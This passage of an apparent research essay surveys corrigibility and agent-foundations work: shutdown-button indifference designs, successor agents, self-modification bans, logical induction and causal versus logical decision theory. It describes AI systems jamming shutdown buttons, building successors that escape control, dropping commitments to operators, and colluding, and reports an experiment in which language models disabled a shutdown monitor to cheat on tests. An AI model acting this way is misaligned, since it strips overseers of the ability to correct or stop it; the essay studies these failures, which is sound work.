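Without the correction, the careful program would score 95 on average (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50), and the fast one −9.1. The AI would choose the careful program unless it could jam the button. With the button jammed, the fast program would score 101, so the AI would do that if jamming lost it fewer than 6 points. The correction removes the reason to jam the button, but it also makes the fast program score higher than the careful one, by 101 to 100. The worse the fast program does in a shutdown, the more points the correction adds to compensate. Soares and colleagues proved that the AI would choose the fast program however small the gain and however great the harm.

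The formula also fails conditions 2 and 3. Suppose the AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects a score of 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the AI expects 10. It can't influence the coin, but it acts as if arranging to be shut down after tails could prevent tails. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about consequences might fix this. They were less hopeful about the problem with successors, because it comes from the same compensation that makes the AI indifferent.

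They saw a conflict between conditions 4 and 5. An AI that does its job exactly as N prescribes cannot use any extra resources to keep the button. If its programmers tell it to keep the button no matter what, it may waste great resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. A task AGI can use some resources to keep the button, since nobody needs the best possible score and its operators would accept losing one point in a hundred. But lowering the target is not enough. If 95 points will do, a program that keeps the button and one that drops it both qualify, and the goal still gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that keeps it.

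### Giving the AI a reason to build obedient successors

Later designs do supply a reason, but people must still specify what counts as a successor and what counts as stopping one. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an AI that runs a car factory and has to stop making gasoline cars when people press a button. With a correction similar to the one above, the AI was indifferent to whether a second production line it built would obey a stop signal. Holtman then added a large penalty for any situation in which an AI pursuing the shutdown score would score too low, and the AI built only a line that it could stop.

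The penalty did not cover a line that made only engines, because the shutdown score counted finished cars. Holtman assumed that an advanced AI would usually want to be able to stop its helpers anyway, since its own plans might change. That would leave the helpers under the AI's control, which helps people only as long as the AI obeys them.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lets the AI freely refuse any correction, so that it has no reason to try to block one. The AI's reward for an action is what it predicts the action would achieve if it refused correction, plus a small bonus for accepting. It therefore works as if nobody will correct it, and accepts correction when somebody does. To cover successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating an agent without this kind of goal, and makes it larger than anything the AI could gain. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that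 create such agents. Hudson suggests that in the short term the list could be approximated as training a neural network on the wrong kind of goal.

Hudson also put the goal in three language models' instructions and gave them programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73 percent of the time with the ordinary goal of passing the tests, and 1 percent of the time with the new goal. This is evidence about whether models accept shutdown, but these models were not building successors.

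Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks an AI's goals so that obedience and a working off switch always outweigh the task. The guarantee extends to agents that the AI creates because Nayebi has them inherit exactly the same goals. If somebody alters one of those agents, no general method can decide whether it will ever disobey, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. No program can solve that problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. According to Nayebi, a check that covers only a fixed number of steps is feasible. That might be enough for a job that ends, provided that everything the AI built stops when the job does.

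The philosopher Elliott Thornley would avoid the balancing act by training an AI to have no preference between a shorter and a longer period of operation, whatever it achieves in each. An AI with gaps like this in its preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so it might have reason to fill the gaps. Thornley replies that the AI can avoid these losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Hudson objects that the method can make the AI less effective without ensuring that it accepts correction.

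A reader of Arbital's entry on indifference thought a much simpler approach would be enough. If an AI adopted its users' preferences about shutdown and self-modification, it would keep its shutdown button because they wanted it to. The reader expected this to work if people could solve the rest of the problem of controlling AI, which is a lot to assume.

### Limits that are only habits

The shutdown designs start from a goal that somebody has written down. A trained AI may have looser limits, such as avoiding a subject only because its training never led it there.

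Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, argues that few properties would last in a very capable mind. Such a mind has to keep gaining knowledge, and he thinks this involves deep change, even to parts its designers thought of as fixed. Its efforts to reach its goals also put pressure on every part of it, and anything that does not have to stay the same will eventually change. If designers want a machine that does not kill everyone to stay that way, they need to know what makes a property last under that pressure.

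A program that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability seems to be a counterexample, because it constantly changes its beliefs without ever changing the rules. Benson-Tilsen answers that a capable mind would outgrow the structure its programmers wrote, and that the items stored as "hypotheses" would no longer be its real hypotheses. One reader found it hard to believe that a very capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from scratch. Another thought it was too unclear how knowledge leads to deep change, and how deep change puts pressure on everything, to assess the argument.

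Those steps matter most for a task AGI. A human engineer can learn a lot of chemistry without their goals changing, and designing nanomachines might require only that kind of learning. Benson-Tilsen's argument is about capable minds in general and doesn't establish how much deep change a bounded task would cause.

Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discussed a more specific case in *Context-dependent consequentialism*. They imagined an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project and needs more computing power. MacDermott thought it might never consider breaking into a server to get some, even if it knew how. It could have learned to combine the habits of human researchers in new ways, and breaking into servers is not one of those habits. In that case, it would pursue goals persistently within research but not everywhere.

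Gillen answered that research is largely noticing that something is missing and finding a way to get it. He claimed that any really original project would have more than ten parts that resembled the AI's training less than finding extra GPUs did. An AI able to do those parts would probably find extra GPUs too.

They also considered an AI whose trainers reward it for working in the style of a particular scientist. MacDermott expected the training to narrow the range of ideas the AI considered. Gillen thought that after six months the AI might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas, and practice having them. If the AI valued the style as a goal, it would be more likely to keep the style even if its work suffered somewhat. By the same reasoning, an AI that avoids a dangerous subject only out of habit may start thinking about it once the habit hinders its work. Gillen accepted that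 an AI with firm rules against certain strategies could exist and be stable, but he thought giving an AI those rules would be about as hard as giving it the right goal.

A commenter hoped for an AI that reconsiders its methods but never its highest commitments, like an accountant who works for the Nazis for forty years and thinks only about accounting. The reply was that whatever stopped the AI from reconsidering those commitments would have to hold through six months of work on an extremely hard problem, while getting in the way of the solution.

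Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for early signs of this danger in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They describe a plan as a stack, with the AI's broadest aims at the top and its next step at the bottom. To do long tasks well, the AI has to notice when a step is failing and go back up the stack. If it reconsiders every level where doing so would change its next action, it will eventually reconsider its commitment to its operators, and it will drop that commitment if it would reject it on examination.

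Lucassen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 quadratic equations that do not factor and told the models to start by factoring. They then compared when the models switched to the quadratic formula with when the models would have recommended switching if asked. Other experiments tested how well models adapt their plans and how stable their preferences are. Larger and more capable models came closer to reconsidering plans when they would have recommended it, but their preferences were less stable. Those models are now old, and changing methods in algebra is very different from giving up obedience. But an AI that invents new technology will need to reconsider its plans often, so its designers cannot simply train that ability away.

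### Forbidding self-modification

A simpler plan is to forbid the AI to change itself, which removes part of the problem. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning programs do not learn to avoid interruption, and that a small change stops another program from learning to avoid it. As Arbital points out, Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the programs could not modify themselves, so the programs needed no reason to keep the off switch. The programs were also easy to interrupt partly because they did not understand that shutdown would keep them from their goals, and an AGI probably would understand this.

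The ban is itself a limit that the AI might try to remove. Its advantage over the other limits is that it only has to prevent the first rewrite, because the AI has to break the ban before it can edit the ban out of its code.

To do that, it has to cover everything that could serve the same purpose as a rewrite. The AI could train a new model, write a planner to run a factory, or leave itself notes that change how it works the next day. Designers here face the same difficulty as Holtman with the engine line and Hudson with the list of forbidden actions. They can avoid defining a successor exactly by drawing the line very broadly, for example by letting the AI run only programs that people have checked. That would slow the project, and a rival might not accept the delay.

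The ban also has to deal with learning. A reader of Arbital's entry on non-self-improving AI asked about a system that keeps finding better features for interpreting its data and trains itself on them. Such a system could end up thinking quite differently, even though it might never edit its code in the usual sense. Yudkowsky did not count the ordinary training of a neural network as the dangerous kind of self-improvement, as long as people still understood what was going on. On that view, the builders have to lock the code and also be able to follow the AI's thinking throughout the job.

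In the same exchange, Christiano asked what the ban adds. He argued that if an AI designs another AI against its operators' wishes, they have already lost control of the first one. He could see a special danger only if AI improves very fast, because a project that had stopped all its outside competitors might then produce a new competitor inside its own computers. Yudkowsky agreed that he had this kind of case in mind. He expected that AI systems that design other AI would add abilities without helping people control them. As a precedent, he mentioned Eurisko, an early program that improved itself to some extent, while its creator, Douglas Lenat, had to handle every problem of control.

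A ban is also unreliable if the AI has strong reasons to get around it. Soares and colleagues compared this kind of safety measure to a poor fix for a toaster that burns bread: adding a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. An AI that can solve problems people cannot may find gaps in a rule that people wrote. A ban therefore leaves designers with a need of type (b), but it requires much less than a goal that would survive any number of rewrites.

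In *Understanding Trust*, Demski recommends asking whether a whole design would preserve itself, even when people think they have ruled out self-modification. A desirable property rarely lasts on its own, because the agent's reasons for keeping it depend on its other properties, which have to last too. For example, an AI might avoid a subject because it believes its operators want it to. If that belief changes, the AI could drop the limit without changing its code.

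Whether a system could perform a pivotal act and still obey the ban depends on the act. An AI built to design better AI would be doing much of what the ban is meant to prevent. Designing nanomachines is easier to reconcile with the ban, because the AI does not have to rewrite itself to design machines simple enough for its operators to check.

The risk lies in the months before the design exists, when the AI has to invent methods, drop the ones that fail and build on what it has learned. Its operators could restart it every day from the same saved copy and let it keep only notes that they can read. This would limit changes in its thinking to what a day's work and the notes could produce. But the AI would lose anything it learned but could not write down, and the operators would have to understand notes on engineering that no person has been able to do. If they couldn't, they would have to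 accept notes they did not understand or give up the job.

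## Reasoning about unproved mathematics: logical uncertainty and logical induction

An AI doing months of engineering work might know every physical law that bears on a design and still not know whether the machine will run. The answer follows from what it knows, but working it out would take too long. This is called logical uncertainty, and a limited system would face it as often as an unlimited one.

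### What probability theory takes for granted

The 87,653rd decimal digit of pi has only one possible value, which a computer can find. Someone who has not looked it up would reasonably say there is a one in ten chance that it is a 7. But standard probability theory does not allow this answer, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning makes the probability of a 7 zero.

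An agent that obeyed the rules would therefore have to be logically omniscient, which means knowing every consequence of its beliefs as soon as it had them. No real agent can do this, because there are infinitely many consequences and each takes time to work out. Nor can an agent learn a digit of pi by observing the world, the way it can learn how a coin landed, because the digit has to be calculated.

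The usual argument for the rules is that somebody whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from anyone who has not, so under this argument ignorance of mathematics counts as a fault along with bad reasoning. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the difficulty by 1950, and in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules. One remedy is to require B to be at least as probable as A only after somebody has proved that A implies B. That leaves open what the probabilities should be before there is a proof, which is when people need them. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and his coauthors felt more confident that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they had no theory for working out how much more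 confident to be.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and his coauthors, who all worked at MIRI, kept the betting argument but limited the bookmaker to strategies that a computer can work out efficiently. A good reasoner may lose to somebody who happens to know more mathematics, but it should not lose without limit to any of these strategies.

In the logical induction model, the reasoner publishes a price for every sentence of a formal language each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents expresses a probability of 60 percent. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner has to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

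A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. Its running time on day n can be at most some fixed power of n. A trader's shares have a value under each way of calling sentences true or false that propositional logic has not yet ruled out, given the proofs listed so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses always stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

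Suppose, for example, that a program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but nobody can prove this in general. Let sentence n be the claim that the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Anyone can prove sentence n by running the program on that input, but the run takes 2ⁿ days. On each day n, the reasoner prices sentence n at 60 cents.

A trader buys one share in sentence 10 on day 10 for 60 cents. The proof arrives on day 1,024, making the share worth $1, and the trader gains 40 cents. It then buys a share in sentence 1,024 and waits again. It never has more than 60 cents at risk and gains 40 cents every time, so its profits have no limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep charging 60 cents, or even 90 cents, because the trader would still gain 10 cents each time. The price of sentence n on day n has to rise toward $1, although the proof will not arrive until day 2ⁿ.

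The trader has to wait for each proof before it buys again. If it bought a share every day, by day 1,024 it would have spent about $614, and the prover would have confirmed only ten of its sentences. Its possible losses would keep growing, so it would not count as exploiting the market, even though every share would eventually pay out.

But waiting also makes the correction slow. After day 1,024, the trader does not buy again until day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that cleverer traders could profit from such a mistake sooner. Still, the criterion does not require a price to be right by any particular date.

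### Finding prices that traders cannot beat

The reasoner has to choose its prices knowing that traders will react to them, which can lead to paradox. Consider the sentence "This sentence's price today is below 50 cents." Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is then false. If they switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would buy or sell at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

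Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to many sentences at once. A list of prices can be treated as a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, but keeps it between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous and never moves a point outside the cube, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged.

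For example, if a trader would buy 0.8 − p shares at a price of p dollars, that point is 80 cents, where it buys nothing. If it would buy one share at any price, the point is $1, where it cannot make a profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to such a point that the trader can gain only a tiny amount.

There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm works through a list of them, adding more each day. It keeps them within budgets and combines their orders into those of a single trading firm. The firm would exploit the market if any trader on the list could, so if the firm cannot exploit the prices, no trader on the list can.

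### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the criterion to meet only two demands, that a computer can carry out the method and that efficient traders cannot exploit it. They then proved that it also meets ten other demands that people had proposed for good reasoning about mathematics. Most of the proofs work like the example above, by describing a trader that would get rich if the demand were not met.

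One of these properties is that every price settles on a limit. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time. In the limit, provable sentences have a price of $1, disprovable ones a price of zero, and those that nobody can prove or disprove a price in between. These limiting prices obey the rules of probability.

No program could have started with prices like these. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies ways of assigning probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic. An assignment that gave probability 1 to exactly the true sentences would define arithmetical truth. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, so it cannot define such an assignment either. The paper finds that a weaker standard, based on what is provable, allows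 assignments that arithmetic can define, but still none that a program can compute. A logical inductor avoids the problem because only its limit has to be fully consistent. Each day's prices are computable, but the inductor has to keep revising them forever.

A logical inductor can also learn patterns long before it has proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced theorems without proofs. Once Hardy had checked enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one. Where there is no pattern to find, the inductor learns the right odds. For digits of pi too far out for any efficient method to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

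The inductor is also well calibrated, in the sense that about 80 percent of the sentences it prices near 80 cents turn out to be true, provided that the proportion settles down. It may not settle down if, for example, the sentences come in groups of one, ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on, and an unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a group are true or all are false. The right price is always 50 cents, but it could look badly wrong for a billion sentences in a row. The inductor is sure to avoid bias in the long run if it can learn how earlier cases turned out before it prices the next one.

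The property of logical inductors closest to MIRI's work on successors is self-trust. Once a logical inductor has learned enough, it gives a sentence a probability of at least about 95 percent, conditional on its own later price for that sentence being above 95 cents. A formal theory that trusted all its own proofs in this way would prove everything, by Löb's theorem. The inductor's trust is only approximate, and it has exceptions. For example, if a sentence states that its own price tomorrow will be below 50 cents, the inductor gives it a probability near zero conditional on that price being 50 cents or more, so it can identify a later price as wrong. But the self-trust theorem covers an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, and an agent deciding whether to switch on a successor of a different design would need more.

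### Guarantees without a deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical." It uses computing power inefficiently, and the proofs give weak bounds on how long its beliefs take to become good.

One of their theorems shows the second problem. If someone changes a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, the result is still a logical inductor. A market could price sentences at random for the first million days and still meet the criterion, as long as its later prices were those of a logical inductor.

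For a task AGI, the lack of a guarantee by any fixed time is a bigger problem than speed. In MIRI's work on self-trust by formal proof, a job with a deadline was one of the easy cases, but here a deadline removes the guarantee. If the job takes a year, a theorem about what happens eventually doesn't constrain any belief the AI will use. The theorems also cover infinite sequences of sentences, whereas an engineer wants to know whether one molecule is safe. Even the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 is a single sentence, and the inductor might assign it a bad probability until its prover settles it.

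The algorithm therefore could not have met a need of type (a), the need for a component of a working system. Soares nevertheless counted it as serious progress on two, perhaps three, of five large problems. He had earlier said he would be thrilled to see serious progress on any of them within five years. He hoped to gain an account of good reasoning that could guide people building a different system.

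### Why MIRI studied it, and whether a task AGI needed it

Soares once argued that the whole problem of AI can be seen as a problem of logical uncertainty. His argument uses a function that takes the AI's next action and returns a score for how good the world will be if the AI takes that action. The AI has to find an action with a high score. If it knows enough about the world, its knowledge determines every score, just as the definition of pi determines its digits, but it cannot compute them all. On this view, designers need a theory of logical uncertainty to search for good actions, and decision theory to define "if the AI takes that action" precisely.

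This is as true of a task AGI as it is of a Sovereign. An AI that designs a protein may know the chemistry and the amino acid sequence without knowing what shape the protein will fold into. Even if designing the protein is its only job, it still has to guess the shape, judge how far to trust the guess, and decide whether a longer calculation is worth the time.

But the same description fits a program that plays Go or searches for proofs, and such programs have become very good without a logical inductor. If every capable system has to cope with logical uncertainty, every AI developer has a reason to work on it, so the problem is a poor match for Soares and Fallenstein's preference for neglected problems specific to alignment. Ordinary research might still not explain how a system copes.

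Soares made his case on those grounds in 2017, in reply to *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* by Daniel Dewey (2017), who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. Soares wrote that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will be uncertain about logical facts as well as observed ones. He said MIRI did not have in mind a concrete failure that would probably happen if developers did not understand the subject. He argued that people need a broad understanding of how the system reasons to make sure that its thinking serves its operators' goals. Developers who understood only uncertainty about observations would have to make many important design decisions by guesswork and trial and error. He hoped that a good theory would help as probability theory does in machine learning, where it can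 explain why a method should work.

Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. In a further reply, MIRI listed several it expected, such as an AI misleading its programmers, but said that open problems usually don't correspond to failures in a simple way. MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once. This is a claim of type (c), and it is hard to test because no particular accident would count as evidence for or against it.

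But it does depend on the theory making a system's reasoning easier to understand, which logical induction only partly does. The criterion is short and clear, but the algorithm is neither, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent." To find out why it gave a molecule a 97 percent chance of being safe, an engineer would have to examine the combined orders of many trading programs.

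In the discussion of Dewey's post, Paul Christiano raised a related problem: logical inductors have reliability problems like those of machine learning, as does Solomonoff induction, an older ideal of learning from observations. For example, a trader that has predicted chemistry well for years will have a large influence on prices. If it then makes one terrible prediction, it loses some money, but the market still meets the criterion, because one mistake does not give anyone unlimited profits. A neural network can likewise do well throughout its training and fail on a new kind of case. If a system's builders have to get it right on the first try, one such mistake could be enough to make them fail.

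Christiano thought MIRI would have to solve these problems or describe induction differently. A theorist might find a way to look inside the hypotheses that an inductor relies on, or work out which kinds of hypothesis can fail catastrophically and exclude them. He expected both approaches to be useful for trained models too. Machine learning researchers can search for inputs on which a model fails and train it on them, or let a system act only when several models agree, and he thought these methods might also help the theory. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on the difficulties that theory and machine learning share, rather than on topics such as logical uncertainty and self-reference. One reader disagreed, at least about Solomonoff induction, arguing that an ideal with such problems is probably the wrong one and that researchers should look for a better ideal instead of patching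 it.

Dewey had more hope for training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and he thought this approach would probably not need MIRI's theory. He gave logical uncertainty as one of two examples of parts of the theory it might need, because learned reasoning might prove unreliable without it, but he called this unlikely. He also thought the subject might give machine learning researchers ideas, which is a much weaker reason to study it than MIRI's.

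The designers of a task AGI had a special reason to ask one question about logical uncertainty, which is how a system should decide what to think about. Yudkowsky wanted the first system to avoid nearly every subject that its job did not require, so its designers would need to control which calculations it spends time on. That is a need of type (b), and logical induction does not meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not choose what to think about. It gradually assigns prices to sentences on every subject the language can express, including the behavior of other AI systems if the language can describe computer programs. A theory of how to direct limited thought toward one decision would have suited the plan much better, but Garrabrant and colleagues left that as an open problem.

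Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. The application it describes is to agents that can read one another's code. Such an agent might cooperate only if it can prove within a set time that the other will cooperate too. With logical induction, it could instead estimate the probability that the other will cooperate and adjust that estimate while it looks for a proof. The survey describes nearly all possible designs for such agents as unexplored, and warns that agents that understand each other this well could also collude against the people they work for. A project that kept its task AGI away from other AI systems would have no use for this application and would avoid the danger of collusion.

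### Logical induction and updateless decisions

*universal inductors*, written after the 2016 paper came out, describes a plan to use the paper's theory for decisions as well as beliefs, in a new version of updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows.

Demski and two coauthors explain the idea with a game against a perfect predictor, who flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a plan to pay is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). After heads, paying costs the agent $10 and gains it nothing. An agent that follows UDT pays anyway, because it judges the plan by the probabilities it had before the flip.

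The predictor could instead use a distant digit of pi, with even for heads and odd for tails. To play the same way, the agent has to go back to what it believed before it calculated the digit. Demski has explained why a logical inductor cannot easily do this. UDT works well for an ideal reasoner whose first beliefs already cover everything it could ever learn, so that learning only rules out possibilities. A logical inductor starts out knowing almost nothing and acquires both the structure and the content of its beliefs over time. On its first day, it might see no connection between the digit and the money, so a plan based on those beliefs would be of little use. By the time it understands the game, it may already have calculated the digit.

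Attempts to get around this began early. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* presents one proposal and a problem it shares with similar ones. These proposals model uncertainty about which theory is true, but a player who has not yet calculated a digit of pi already has a settled theory and lacks only the calculation.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* connects the problem to reflective stability. In one of its cases, an agent does not yet know a certain fact but knows it will take $10 whatever the fact turns out to be. It might wish it could commit now to taking $5, because others would treat it better if they expected that, and it would then prefer to replace its own way of making decisions. The post compares this to poker, where a player tries to act the same way with a good hand as with a bad one. The other obstacle is getting an inductor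 to reason sensibly about actions it is not going to take. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* suggests that solving this might also provide a substitute for updatelessness, since the agent could consider what would have happened if it had followed a different strategy.

In March 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketched what they believed were the first published tiling theorems for UDT. They showed that an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if its success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. They found this unsatisfying because such an agent has no later decisions to trust, and no real agent could calculate its whole plan at once.

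They obtained a similar result for an agent that makes one choice at a time, but only by assuming that it coordinates well with itself, an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable." An agent can fail to do this. Suppose somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, it chooses red, because red is worth $4 on average and green is worth $2. If it reasons the same way both times, it gets $5 instead of $10.

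Both theorems also take the agent's starting probabilities as given. They do not show how a reasoner that cannot work out all the consequences of its beliefs would get probabilities that UDT can use, so the mismatch with logical induction remains.

Whether the misfit would have been a problem for a task AGI depends on who can predict the AGI. Another AI that had read its code might act differently depending on what the AGI would have done if a digit of pi had been different, but molecules would not.

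## Decision theory and the first limited system

The main theories of rational choice agree about most ordinary decisions but disagree when someone copies or predicts the agent. If a task AGI never deals with anyone who can predict it, the choice between these theories may matter very little. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in a 2018 Facebook exchange with the AI researcher Michael Cohen. His comments there are the most direct answer anyone at MIRI gave to whether the first limited system needed a better decision theory.

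### Causal and logical decision theory

Suppose two copies of the same program run in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each is designed to get as much money as it can for itself. Each can either take $1 or have $10 sent to the other copy.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences. Neither copy can affect what the other does. Whether the other copy sends $10 or nothing, a copy gets $1 more by taking the dollar, so both take it and each ends up with $1.

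Under logical decision theory (LDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The copies run the same program on the same problem, so they will either both take the dollar and get $1 each or both send the money and get $10 each. An LDT agent therefore sends the money. It treats an accurate prediction like a copy, even if the predictor made it years earlier.

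LDT is a family of theories that includes updateless decision theory and functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he also sets out the argument for it. FDT's supporters judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent that has it. They therefore recommend, oddly, that an agent facing blackmail reveal its own secret. This hurts the agent if the threat has already arrived, but a blackmailer who can predict this response has no reason to make the threat. A CDT agent pays whenever exposure would be worse, which makes it a good target.

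The copies in the two rooms do not send money out of kindness. Soares has argued against the hope that game theory would lead an AI following LDT to leave humanity a few stars. LDT may help an AI get what it wants, but people would still have to make it want the right things.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

Cohen was more than 99 percent sure that an aligned superintelligence that followed CDT would bring about an "existential win". He agreed with MIRI about nearly everything else, but wanted it to move effort from decision theory to problems he thought people did have to solve, such as how to give an AI goals about its environment. He knew that a CDT agent able to change itself would soon adopt another decision theory, but he trusted any new version that an aligned agent chose to hand power to.

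Yudkowsky answered that the first AGI should only do a bounded task that protects the world from an unaligned AGI built three months later. "You could plausibly get away with using a CDT agent for this," he continued, on three conditions:

1. The agent thinks only about a bounded range of things near to it in space, time and probability.
2. It is not superintelligent in every domain.
3. It is not free to modify itself, so it keeps the first two properties.

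He did not explain each condition separately, but their purposes can be inferred. If an AI thinks about distant civilizations and concludes that one of them is probably running many simulations of it, it may decide that it is likely to be inside a simulation whose operator can reward or punish it. That gives even a CDT agent a reason to do what the operator wants. An AI that thinks only about its factory would not reach this conclusion. Limits on time and probability likewise keep it from bargaining with AI systems that people might build next century, or that almost certainly don't exist. The second condition helps if the first fails, because an AI that is brilliant at chemistry but poor at modeling other minds would struggle to predict what they will do.

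The third condition also deals with a problem in CDT, which is not reflectively stable. Suppose a CDT agent expects to play the two-room game against a copy of itself that will be made tomorrow. It has reason to change itself today into an agent that sends the money, because the change will cause the copy to send money too. If the copy was made yesterday, nothing the agent does today can affect it, so the agent will still take the dollar. Yudkowsky calls the agent that results from such changes Son-of-CDT. It cooperates with copies and predictors that its change could influence, and treats the others as CDT would.

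The conditions added little to the plan, since Yudkowsky already wanted the first system to avoid subjects outside its job. Making such limits last is equally difficult whichever decision theory the system follows.

### An ultimatum over ten dollars

Outside those conditions, Yudkowsky expected an LDT agent to be able to take nearly everything a CDT agent had. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

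Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal, and each player understands how the other decides. The LDT agent refuses any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent predicts this and treats it as a fact about the world. It can offer $9.99 and keep one cent, or offer less and get nothing, so it offers $9.99.

The LDT agent holds out because it has already worked out that the CDT agent will pay. If it had found that the CDT agent would never offer more than $5, it would have gained nothing by holding out. So the CDT agent loses $4.99 because of how it makes decisions. It ignores this connection because offering less now will not cause the LDT agent to have reached a different conclusion earlier.

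An LDT agent would not do as well against another LDT agent. Yudkowsky has proposed that a player who receives an unfair offer should accept it only some of the time. If the proposer tries to keep $6, the other player accepts with a probability of five in six, so the proposer gets $5 on average, the same as from an even split. If the proposer tries to keep $9.99, the other player accepts about half the time, and the average is again $5. The proposer therefore gains nothing by trying to keep more than half. A CDT agent cannot keep to this rule, because once it receives an offer, it prefers any amount of money to none.

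### Why the successor stays exploitable

Cohen then asked about an agent free to modify itself at a time when no other AGI exists. It seemed to him that such an agent could work all this out in advance and replace itself with something unexploitable before any dangerous opponent arrived.

Yudkowsky said it could not. Suppose the CDT agent can build either a flexible successor, which offers whatever the LDT agent will accept, or a stubborn one, which never offers more than $5. The table shows how much each successor would keep.

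| | LDT agent accepts $5 | LDT agent refuses anything below $9.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible successor | $5 | $0.01 |
| Stubborn successor | $5 | $0 |

Because the CDT agent does not think its choice of successor can affect how the LDT agent bargains, it compares the two successors within each column. The flexible one does equally well in the first column and one cent better in the second, so the CDT agent builds it. The LDT agent can foresee this and holds out for $9.99. If the CDT agent had accounted for the link between its choice and the LDT agent's, it would have compared $5 for the stubborn successor with one cent for the flexible one.

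On this argument, the weakness is reflectively stable. The CDT agent can see that its successor will do badly, but by its own standards no other successor would do better. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT was unsuitable for ambitious projects such as coherent extrapolated volition, the goal he once intended for a Friendly AI. He added that nobody should attempt such projects with a first AGI anyway.

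Cohen doubted that the LDT agent could tell which agents counted as sons of CDT. If it bullied every agent created after some CDT agent had existed, it would have to bully everyone, because at least one human has already followed CDT. If it treated some new agents fairly, the CDT agent would build one of those. He asked whether an LDT system would get only one cent if its human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and that its properties are as well defined as CDT's. Cohen was not persuaded, because the best successor depends on which opponents the agent expects to meet.

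He is right that there is a gap. If the LDT agent responds only to the code in front of it, a CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to write different code. The LDT agent therefore has to respond to why somebody wrote the code. It must also be willing to turn down $5 from a stubborn successor and get nothing, because otherwise the CDT agent would gain by building one. A sufficiently good predictor might behave this way, but Yudkowsky gave only an informal argument that it would.

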